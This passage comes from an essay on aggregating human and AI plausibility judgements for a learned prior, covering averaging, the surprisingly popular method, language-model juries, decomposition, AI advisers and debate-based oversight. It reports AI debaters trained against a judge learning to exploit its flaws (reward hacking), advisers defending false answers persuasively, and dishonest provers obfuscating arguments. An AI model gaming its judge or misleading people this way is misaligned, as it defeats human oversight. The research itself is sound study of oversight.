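The 50% figure probably overstates what averaging can achieve. The model treats bias as a single tendency to overestimate or underestimate the chance of change across all the questions. If people overestimate the likelihood of events with a good story behind them and underestimate the rest, the errors may cancel across questions, and the model will count them as noise. But people who like the same stories will make the same errors, so averaging their forecasts won't remove those errors. Satopää and colleagues acknowledge that their noise estimate could include systematic effects that the model leaves out.

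Averaging can also introduce a bias. If an event has a 1% chance, people can overestimate it by a lot but underestimate it by at most one percentage point, so the average tends to be too high. The reverse happens near 100%, so averages end up too close to 50%. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022), a later study of the same tournaments, found that averaging untrained people's forecasts improved the Brier score by about 0.07 by reducing noise, but worsened it by about 0.02 by increasing bias and losing information. Increasing the crowd from 5 people to 75 helped a little but did not remove the pull towards 50%. Averaging on a scale that stretches out the probabilities near 0 and 100% removed almost all of that pull.

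The choice of scale matters more for a learned prior, because most detailed hypotheses are very improbable. Suppose nine people give a hypothesis a probability of 0.1% and one gives it 10%. The ordinary average is about 1.1%, which is 2.4 nats above the majority's estimate. Averaging the logarithms gives 0.16%, which is only 0.5 nats above it. But the higher average may be closer to the truth if the one person knows something the others don't.

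### The surprisingly popular answer

When an informed minority disagrees with the majority, we may be able to identify the minority from what people expect others to say. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed asking people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. Their method chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

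For example, most people answer "yes" when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, because it is the state's best-known city. They expect almost everyone to agree. People who answer "no" know that the capital is Harrisburg, but they expect many others to answer "yes". Both groups therefore predict a high share of "yes" answers. The actual share is lower than predicted, so the method chooses "no". Giving more weight to confident people does not help, because the two groups are about equally confident.

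To see why this works, suppose 90% of people would say "yes" if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would if it were not. People know these figures but not whether Philadelphia is the capital, so they predict that between 60% and 90% will say "yes." If Philadelphia is not the capital, the actual share of "yes" answers is 60%, which is below the average prediction. A majority says "yes" in both cases, so the majority's answer alone doesn't show whether Philadelphia is the capital.

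Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 questions, and it made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It reduced errors by 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where people mostly predicted that others would be evenly split. The method also helped in judging whether a work of art cost more than $30,000. When a work was worth $100,000, an average professional had a 30% chance of putting it above $30,000, but a majority of professionals did so only 10% of the time. Each professional had sensibly allowed for most art being cheap, and adding up their votes counted this again for every voter.

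The method might even correct the conjunction fallacy. Suppose 85% of people choose the longer statement about Linda and expect 95% of others to do the same. The remaining 15% recognise this as a common mistake and expect 80% of people to make it. The average prediction is about 93%, but only 85% choose the longer statement. The shorter one is therefore more popular than people predicted, so the method picks it.

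This depends on some people knowing better and realising that they are in the minority. If everyone overrates tidy explanations without noticing, their predictions of each other's judgements contain no clue to the error. Prelec and colleagues also warn that people might give false predictions to help a favoured answer win. A project could train a second model on these predictions and look for hypotheses where the two models disagree. But if the search scored hypotheses partly on this disagreement, it would also find ones where the disagreement came from mistakes in one of the models.

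### Extremising

Even an unbiased average can be too cautious if each judge knows something different. Suppose two possibilities are equally likely at first, and each of three people has an independent piece of evidence that favours the same one by 3 to 1. Each person says 75%, so the average is also 75%. Someone who had all three pieces of evidence would multiply the odds by 27 and say 96%. Extremising corrects for this by moving the average away from the starting probability. In this example, multiplying the log odds by three gives the right answer.

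If all three people have the same piece of evidence, 75% is already right, and extremising to 96% makes the forecast badly overconfident. The correction requires an estimate of how much information the judges share. The aggregator that worked best overall for Satopää and colleagues in 2022 estimates this partly from how much people disagree. It improved forecasts by reducing noise and bias and by using information better. It helped most with large crowds of untrained people who worked alone. For crowds almost entirely of teammates, a plain average on the stretched scale did better, because teammates had already shared what they knew and their remaining disagreements were mostly noise.

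The starting probability matters too. In the tournaments, the aggregator moved forecasts away from 50%, but few hypotheses start at 50%. Suppose a hypothesis starts at 10% and three people each have independent evidence that favours it by 3 to 1. Each person says 25%, but the combined evidence raises the probability to 75%. Moving the average away from 50% would lower it to about 4%, even though all the evidence supports the hypothesis.

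Experts can also share a mistaken belief, and combining their judgements would not correct it. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps, and mathematicians eventually reduced this to about n log n. In an October 2026 note, David Harvey described the widespread belief that nobody could do better. That month OpenAI published an algorithm found by AI that takes very slightly fewer steps, as Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026).

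Suppose a hundred specialists had each been 95% sure beforehand that n log n was the limit. Their average would also have been 95%, and doubling its log odds would have raised it to 99.7%. They all knew about the same methods and the same failed attempts to improve on them, so their agreement was hardly better evidence than one specialist's opinion. Choosing the surprisingly popular answer would have helped only if some of them had known a reason to doubt the limit. Their belief may still have been reasonable, since one in twenty claims that deserve 95% confidence is false. But however many specialists took part, a prior learned from them would have scored any hypothesis that relied on faster multiplication about 3 nats lower than its opposite.

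### Juries of language models

Language models can provide thousands of judgements at low cost, so researchers may want to use a panel of models instead of a panel of people. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested this kind of panel by asking one model several times which of two AI answers was better and taking the majority verdict. On a test designed to mislead judges, the errors of repeated verdicts had correlations of 0.944 to 0.972 for Qwen3 models and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax models.

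As a rough guide, the averaging formula implies that the noise in the judges' average cannot fall below ρ × noise², the level 1/ρ independent judges would reach, however many judges take part. An unlimited number of Qwen3 verdicts would therefore reduce noise at most as much as 1.06 independent verdicts, and an unlimited number from MiniMax at most as much as about 1.5. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one verdict, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Predictions of a jury's accuracy were typically off by 8 or 9 percentage points when they assumed independent verdicts, and by less than 1 when they allowed for the correlation.

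Juries made up of different models also did worse than they would have if the models' errors had been independent. Models trained on much the same text probably share many mistakes. A panel of models could still reduce random variation in a learned prior's scores, but agreement among the models would not be good evidence that a judgement is right.

The surprisingly popular method may offer little help here. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) proved that, for crowds of language models in their setting, the method separates right answers from wrong ones no better on average than a majority vote. They explain that models have less of the shared bias that the method exploits in people. However, their main analysis assumes that every model does at least as well as chance and that the models' errors are independent given the right answer. These assumptions largely exclude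 the shared errors in Yang's juries.

Under the same assumptions, Ai and colleagues show that on a question with two possible answers, a judge who is right with probability x should get a weight of ln(x/(1 − x)). This is 2.2 for someone who is right 90% of the time and 0.4 for someone who is right 60% of the time, so one judge of the first kind can outvote five of the second. Finding x normally requires questions with known answers, which plausibility judgements rarely have. Ai and colleagues instead estimate x from how often models agree with each other, and their weighted votes beat simple majorities on several tests. But models that share a mistake also agree with each other, so the method could give them too much weight.

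### Several estimates from one model

Asking one model for several estimates in a single answer would take even less compute. Jhang tested this in the study that also looked for a status quo effect. Models gave either one estimate or five weighted estimates, which a program then averaged. One question described Tomasz, a keen hiker who records every bird he sees, and asked how likely it was that he both drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. A model answered 2% when asked for one estimate, and when asked for five it gave estimates from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.9%.

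Asking for five estimates helped some models and harmed others. An irrelevant random number placed before a question moved Qwen3's single estimates by about 95% of the relevant distance on a logarithmic scale, but this fell to 34% when the model gave five estimates. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the influence rose from 4% to 20%. Jhang also planned 45 formal tests of various biases and of the effect of asking for five estimates. Eleven found an effect in a consistent direction, but only one effect was clearly larger than the minimum Jhang had set in advance, and it was harmful. After gpt-oss-120b learned that an event had happened, its estimates of the event's probability were 10 points further from 100% when it gave five estimates instead of one. Claude Sonnet 5.5 improved by 4 points on the same task.

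A follow-up experiment measured the effect of asking for weights separately from the effect of using them in the average. On problems that required combining a base rate with evidence, asking for weights increased the average error by 2.75 percentage points. Using the weights rather than ignoring them changed the error by only 0.05 points. The request had changed the estimates themselves, so a better way of averaging them would not have removed the added error.

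Asking one person to guess several times has similar limits. Gaertig and Simmons (2021), in *The Psychology of Second Guesses*, found that averaging a person's guesses does not always improve them, and that it depends on how the person makes the second guess. Someone who adjusts the first guess slightly will probably keep most of its error. A second guess is more likely to help if the person starts over with different evidence.

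## What decomposition, AI assistance and debate can correct

Averaging doesn't remove errors that the judges share, so Christiano's plan depends on amplification. Its central claim is that someone with enough time, advisers and arguments would have a better prior than the same person alone. This is plausible when the person lacks something that help can supply. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, name five weaknesses in human supervision of AI: biased judgement, contested values, limited attention, limited counterfactual reasoning, and the difficulty of checking work beyond one's expertise. Helpers can supply attention and expertise, but it is less clear that they can supply unbiased judgement, because the person still decides which helper to believe.

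### Splitting the question

Forecasters often use decomposition for quantities that are hard to guess directly. Someone who wants to know how much milk a city drinks in a year can multiply its population by a guess at how much one person drinks. *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) studied when this works. In data from two earlier studies, decomposition improved accuracy on nine problems with extreme and uncertain answers, but not on six others. In a new experiment with 1,078 estimates from 280 people on ten new problems, it again helped when the answer was extreme and uncertain.

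The way errors combine may explain why. Suppose someone splits a quantity into three factors and is typically wrong about each by a factor of two, or 0.7 nats. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product is typically wrong by √3 × 0.7, or 1.2 nats, a factor of about 3.3. That is better than a direct guess that is wrong by a factor of ten, but worse than one that is wrong by a factor of two. If all three errors go in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of eight. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, a later handbook chapter by MacGregor, warns that multiplication is especially sensitive to correlated errors in the parts.

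The probability of a long hypothesis is extreme and uncertain, which is a reason to break it into parts. But a bias pushes the estimate for every part in the same direction, so 0.1 nats of bias on each of 1,000 statements adds up to 100 nats. Decomposition corrects a bias only if the bias shrinks or disappears when the question gets smaller. Base-rate neglect sometimes does, for example when people count cases instead of weighing percentages. A preference for familiar claims probably doesn't, because even a single sentence can seem familiar.

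Ought (2020), a research organisation, tested whether people can judge an argument when each person sees only one step. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims, and supported those with short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step and estimated how likely its conclusion was, given the support offered. The claim counted as true only if every step passed.

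| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Smaller claims, each with quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

These figures overstate the method's accuracy because Ought chose the pass marks after seeing the results. Three other pass marks for the longest arguments gave accuracies of 55%, 59% and 67%. The judges also disagreed widely about the same step, and the experiment was too small to show whether the extra level of argument helped.

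Splitting the argument into steps did not stop judges from leaning towards "true". Their average rating was above 50% for most steps, even when the expert had written the claim to be false. The last row of the table uses a very strict pass mark to make up for this. A claim passed only if, on every step, nearly the lowest of the seven or eight ratings was above 23%.

With a more ordinary pass mark, nine false claims got through, and in eight of them the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The supporting claims established that the reviewer discussed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading, but not that the politics were the reason for the excitement. In fact, the reviewer admired the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could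 reply only with quotations, none of which revealed the gap. The supporting claims fitted together well enough for judges to supply the missing link themselves, much as jurors complete a story. The error occurred within a single step, and splitting that step further might have exposed it, but only if someone had noticed that a step was missing.

Bowkis and colleagues expect that some parts of any hard research question will remain matters of judgement on which experts disagree. They think decomposition is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but consider it an open question how often this is true.

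### Advice from one AI system

An adviser can supply a fact or an argument that a person lacks, but the person has to tell good advice from bad. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* measured how well people do this with claims about COVID-19. In 448 sessions, people said whether a claim was true, questioned an adviser (OpenAI's GPT-4o) over three rounds, and answered again. The researchers had the adviser defend the true answer in about half the sessions and the false one in the rest. The table shows how often people's final answers were right.

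| | Person was right at first | Person was wrong at first |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser defended the true answer | 90% | 75% |
| Adviser defended the false answer | 49% | 19% |

The adviser corrected three quarters of people's mistakes when it argued for the truth, but talked them out of half of their correct answers when it argued against the truth. Overall accuracy fell only from 61% to 60%.

A real adviser would be right more often than a coin. If people responded in the same way to an adviser that was right 90% of the time, their accuracy would be about 79%. This is much better than the 61% they managed alone, but worse than the 90% they would get by always agreeing with the adviser. People in Recchia's experiments also did slightly worse than the AI they were checking.

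Advice can therefore correct a bias that the adviser doesn't share. An adviser with the same bias will usually confirm the mistake, and about four in five people kept their wrong answer after hearing it defended. This is a risk for a learned prior, because a language model trained on human text and ratings may favor the same hypotheses as the raters.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports a related problem with AI judges. When a judge sees one proposed answer and checking it is harder than producing something plausible, neither a larger judge nor a more varied set of judges restores reliable supervision. The paper recommends that the judge commit to its own answer before using the proposed one. This does not seem to be enough for people, since everyone in the COVID-19 study recorded an answer before hearing from the adviser. The UK AI Security Institute asks in its research agenda,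 *Cognitive Science*, whether raters tend to ignore AI help or follow it slavishly, and the people in the COVID-19 study did some of each.

Advice about a prior also has to leave out the data, D. Suppose D favours a hypothesis by 5 nats, and an adviser that has learned from D truthfully tells a rater that the hypothesis is very likely. If the rater's plausibility judgement rises by 5 nats, the search will count the same evidence again when it scores the forecasts, and the hypothesis will gain 10 nats instead of 5. The adviser would need to know a lot about the world and nothing about D, which is hard to arrange if D resembles anything in its training data.

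### Debate

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, describe debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner. In their example, the judge asks where to go on holiday, and one system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska system objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The Bali system replies that an express service takes only two weeks, and the Alaska system has no answer. The judge has followed only one line of argument. But if the Alaska system debates well, it chose the objection most likely to succeed, so that objection's failure is evidence that others would have failed too.

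Whether debate leads to the truth depends on the judge. A biased judge who is willing to adjust when a debater points out the bias could reach unbiased conclusions. A judge who accepts anything that supports the bias would reward debaters for supplying it, and training would make the bias worse. Irving and Askell suspect that debate helps judges above some threshold of ability and harms those below it, though they call this an intuition. They wanted social scientists to run experiments on how well people judge debates, using human debaters where AI was not yet good enough.

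One such experiment, the COVID-19 study, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics. It compared the single adviser with a debate between two copies of GPT-4o. Debate raised accuracy from 63% to 70%, and both groups gained about 7 points. Among people with mainstream views, 9% of debates turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 23% of sessions with a single adviser.

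The study is weaker evidence about bias than it seems, because the two groups started with almost the same accuracy (64% and 62%), so their general views had hardly affected how often they were right about these claims. Debate corrected 62% of the wrong answers people had given with low confidence, but only 33% of those given with high confidence. Even after a debate, people were overconfident. Their Brier score was 0.231, only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. With a single adviser, it was 0.335.

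Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) designed a better test of bias, with 507 people, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They asked each person a general question about one of ten scientific and technical developments, such as whether anyone had built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and then a narrower question whose wrong answer agreed with the wrong general belief. In the supersonic example, the right answer to the narrower question was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the wrong answer was that the government paid for exploratory research and gave up. Someone who thinks such aircraft never existed will find the wrong answer easier to believe. A learned prior has a similar problem when one mistaken belief makes a whole family of hypotheses look plausible.

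Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated the narrower question, with three turns each of at most 100 words. After reading a debate, 92 people answered the same question again, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. About 21% switched from wrong to right and 4% from right to wrong. Another 80 people questioned a single adviser. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. A third group of 89 read a debate and then answered a different question about the same topic. Their accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% on the first question, but this difference could also be chance.

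The 16-point gain is probably an overestimate. Two other groups read the same kind of debate, and had gained 11 and 4 points before they discussed it with people or AI systems. Across all three groups, which included 324 people, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. The table divides these people by the general belief they started with.

| General belief | People | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
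|---|---|---|---|
| True | 181 | 65% | 70% |
| False | 143 | 28% | 44% |

People with a false general belief gained the most from debate, so debate reduced the bias. But most of them still chose the wrong answer, and a larger crowd of such people would be more likely to get it wrong.

Carro and colleagues took people who had read the same debate, sorted them afterwards into 72 groups of three, and combined their votes. When they weighted each vote by the person's confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. A simple majority vote got only two fewer groups right after the debate. The weighted vote after the debate was right 86% of the time in groups where most members had started with the true general belief, and 44% of the time where most had started with the false one. The 65.3% therefore depends on having equal numbers of both kinds of group. If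 nearly everyone shared a bias, few groups would have a majority that started with the true belief. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

A project that needed thousands of debates might use AI judges to save money. Carro and colleagues tested several models as judges, all weaker than the debaters and since overtaken by newer models. When the judges had no instructions about what to believe, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79% and that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. When the judges were told to hold the false general belief, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 4% to 20% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13% to 8%. Those models may simply have been following their instructions, although the instructions also told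 them to change their minds if the debate gave them strong reasons.

Panels of AI judges did not reliably help either. In panels of three copies of one model, a lone correct judge switched to the wrong verdict during discussion 26% of the time, while a lone incorrect judge switched to the right one 18% of the time. In panels of different models, lone incorrect judges switched more often than lone correct ones, and discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58% to 64%.

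### What the debaters need to know

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when it gives judges information they lack. They also cite *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) for the finding that debate helps only when the debaters can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can. That paper describes earlier research in which debate did best of four oversight games, but all four worked less well as the AI system's lead over its overseer grew.

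This condition is hard to meet for plausibility judgements. A debater can point out that Z contradicts a known fact, that the rater has overlooked a rival hypothesis, or that a longer hypothesis can't be more probable than a shorter one it contains. So debate should be good at correcting errors of knowledge and some errors of logic. But there may be no fact that settles how much weight simplicity deserves, and a debater who argued for less weight would be asking the rater to abandon a preference that seems reasonable.

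The debaters in the COVID-19 study and in Carro's experiment had not trained against their judges. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studied systems that train on the verdicts of a weaker AI judge, and found that debate reduced exploitation of the judge's flaws compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. It still predicts that debaters will learn to exploit the judge by default unless the rules restrict them, and warns that results may differ for questions without a clear right answer. A bias that survived ordinary debate in Carro's experiment would be an obvious target for a debater trained to win.

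### Debates that allow for unknown errors

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving try to design a debate that remains safe when people make mistakes and nobody knows where. They assume that people answer at most a fraction ε of questions wrongly. One AI system, the advocate, argues that a statement is true, and another, the critic, argues against it. The critic picks at most a fraction ε of the questions and may replace the human answer to any of them. If both systems have unlimited ability, the advocate can win only with an argument that would survive any pattern of human errors within that limit.

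Suppose ε is 1% and the advocate's case rests on the majority of 100 human answers, all favourable, to equally common questions. If those questions make up 5% of all questions, the critic can replace 20 of the answers, and most are still favourable. If they make up only 0.5%, the critic can replace all 100, and the advocate loses even if the statement is true.

The result therefore depends on which questions count towards the total. Researchers could count the questions people ordinarily answer, but trained debaters can still steer towards strange ones, as the search for Z can. They could instead count the questions that debates reach, which they can identify from the trained debaters' behaviour, but they would still have to assume that people get few of them wrong. That assumption is less plausible, because a debater defending a falsehood benefits from finding questions that people get wrong.

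A reader of the note objected that all the questions relevant to one specialised claim may be a tiny fraction of the total, so the critic could replace every useful answer and no argument would succeed. A hypothesis about protein folding would probably have this problem. In the same discussion, one suggestion for choosing ε was to raise it until the debates stopped producing useful results, then lower it a little. The choice of ε would then depend on how cautious a project could be while still getting useful results, which may have little to do with how often people are wrong.

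The critic's set of questions is also far too large to write down. Hilton and Irving propose saving a copy of the critic at the start and asking it whether each question belongs to the set, one question at a time. Resetting the copy after every question keeps its answers independent of how the debate is going, and random checks would show whether it was rejecting too many questions. The idea comes from cross-examination, a method that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues developed at OpenAI in 2019 and describe in *Writeup*. Their human debaters had learned to win by using ambiguous language, and cross-examination was meant to prevent this. The saved copy of the critic would have to work out a great deal in advance, and Hilton and Irving don't know how to avoid this.

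Their assumption suits rare mistakes, but a bias triggered by a hypothesis's content affects every hypothesis with that content. If a third of hypotheses tell a tidy causal story and people overrate all of them, ε must be at least a third, and a critic who could replace a third of all human answers could defeat almost any argument. A search that favours tidy stories would raise that fraction further by showing people more of them. The assumption also treats answers as either right or wrong, while plausibility judgements are wrong by degrees. Small errors can't be ignored, because they can add up over a long hypothesis.

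Hilton and Irving hope that other methods can deal with errors when we know where they occur. These would include several of the best-studied biases, since psychologists know fairly well which questions produce the conjunction fallacy or base-rate neglect. Raters would need a separate remedy for each of these biases, and the protocol would handle the rare errors that remained.

### Long arguments and correlated evidence

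Debate can also fail when neither side can find the flaw in a long argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a very large number that is the product of two primes. A dishonest debater says that the number is prime, splits the range of possible factors into, say, ten parts, and claims of each part that it contains no factor. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, so at least one of the ten claims is false. But finding a factor could take impossibly long, so the honest debater cannot say which one.

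In prover–estimator debate, one system, the prover, splits a claim into parts, and another, the estimator, assigns each part a probability. The prover must then pick a part and say whether its probability is too high or too low. The debate continues with that part, and a person judges only the small claim at the end. If exactly one of the ten claims about factors is false, the estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true while stating that they can't all be true. The prover doesn't know which claim is false either, so it has no reliable way to show that any of these probabilities is far off.

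Multiplying ten probabilities of 90% as if they were independent would give the original claim a 35% chance. The estimator correctly assigns it 0%, because its probabilities account for how the parts depend on each other. But capturing this dependence requires a probability for every combination of true and false parts. There are 1,024 combinations for ten parts and more than a billion for thirty, so each split has to be small. When the debate moves on to one part, it keeps only that part's own probability, so a connection between statements in distant parts of Z could easily be lost.

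Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator can, on average, beat a dishonest prover without much more computation than the prover uses. An honest prover is sure of winning only if the argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts create only small doubts about its conclusion. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing, for some modest number ρ. (This ε is not the share of questions people get wrong.) Suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works. Critics would have to overturn a quarter of the positive studies to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem caused by an earlier definition of stability.

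A long hypothesis is much less stable than a majority of studies. Suppose Z asserts 1,000 statements, each with a 0.1% chance of being false, and no two are ever false together. Then one of them is always false, so Z is never true, and ρ is 1,000. The protocol is designed to reject unstable arguments because it can't tell which ones are sound. This caution is sensible when judging whether an AI system is safe, but a learned prior that worked this way would penalise detailed theories even when they were true.

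The proof also treats the person who judges the final claim as an oracle, so any bias in their judgement would affect the result. The AI Security Institute's agenda lists a trial with human participants among the work still to be done.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that no existing protocol combines correlated evidence satisfactorily, and they trace the problem back to Christiano's original proposal. They imagine ten papers that each suggest an AI system is safe, all relying on the same assumption about how such systems behave. If each paper would double the odds by itself, the ten together could provide as much as 6.9 nats of evidence if they are independent, or as little as 0.7 if they overlap completely, even if a person had judged each one correctly.

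An AI system could choose a few key pieces of evidence for a person to weigh together, which would make the connections easier to see, but the person would be relying on the system's choice. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest testing whether AI systems can combine judgements about related events. Researchers could run these tests on past events, where the record shows which ones happened together, before asking anyone to combine a thousand judgements about a new theory.
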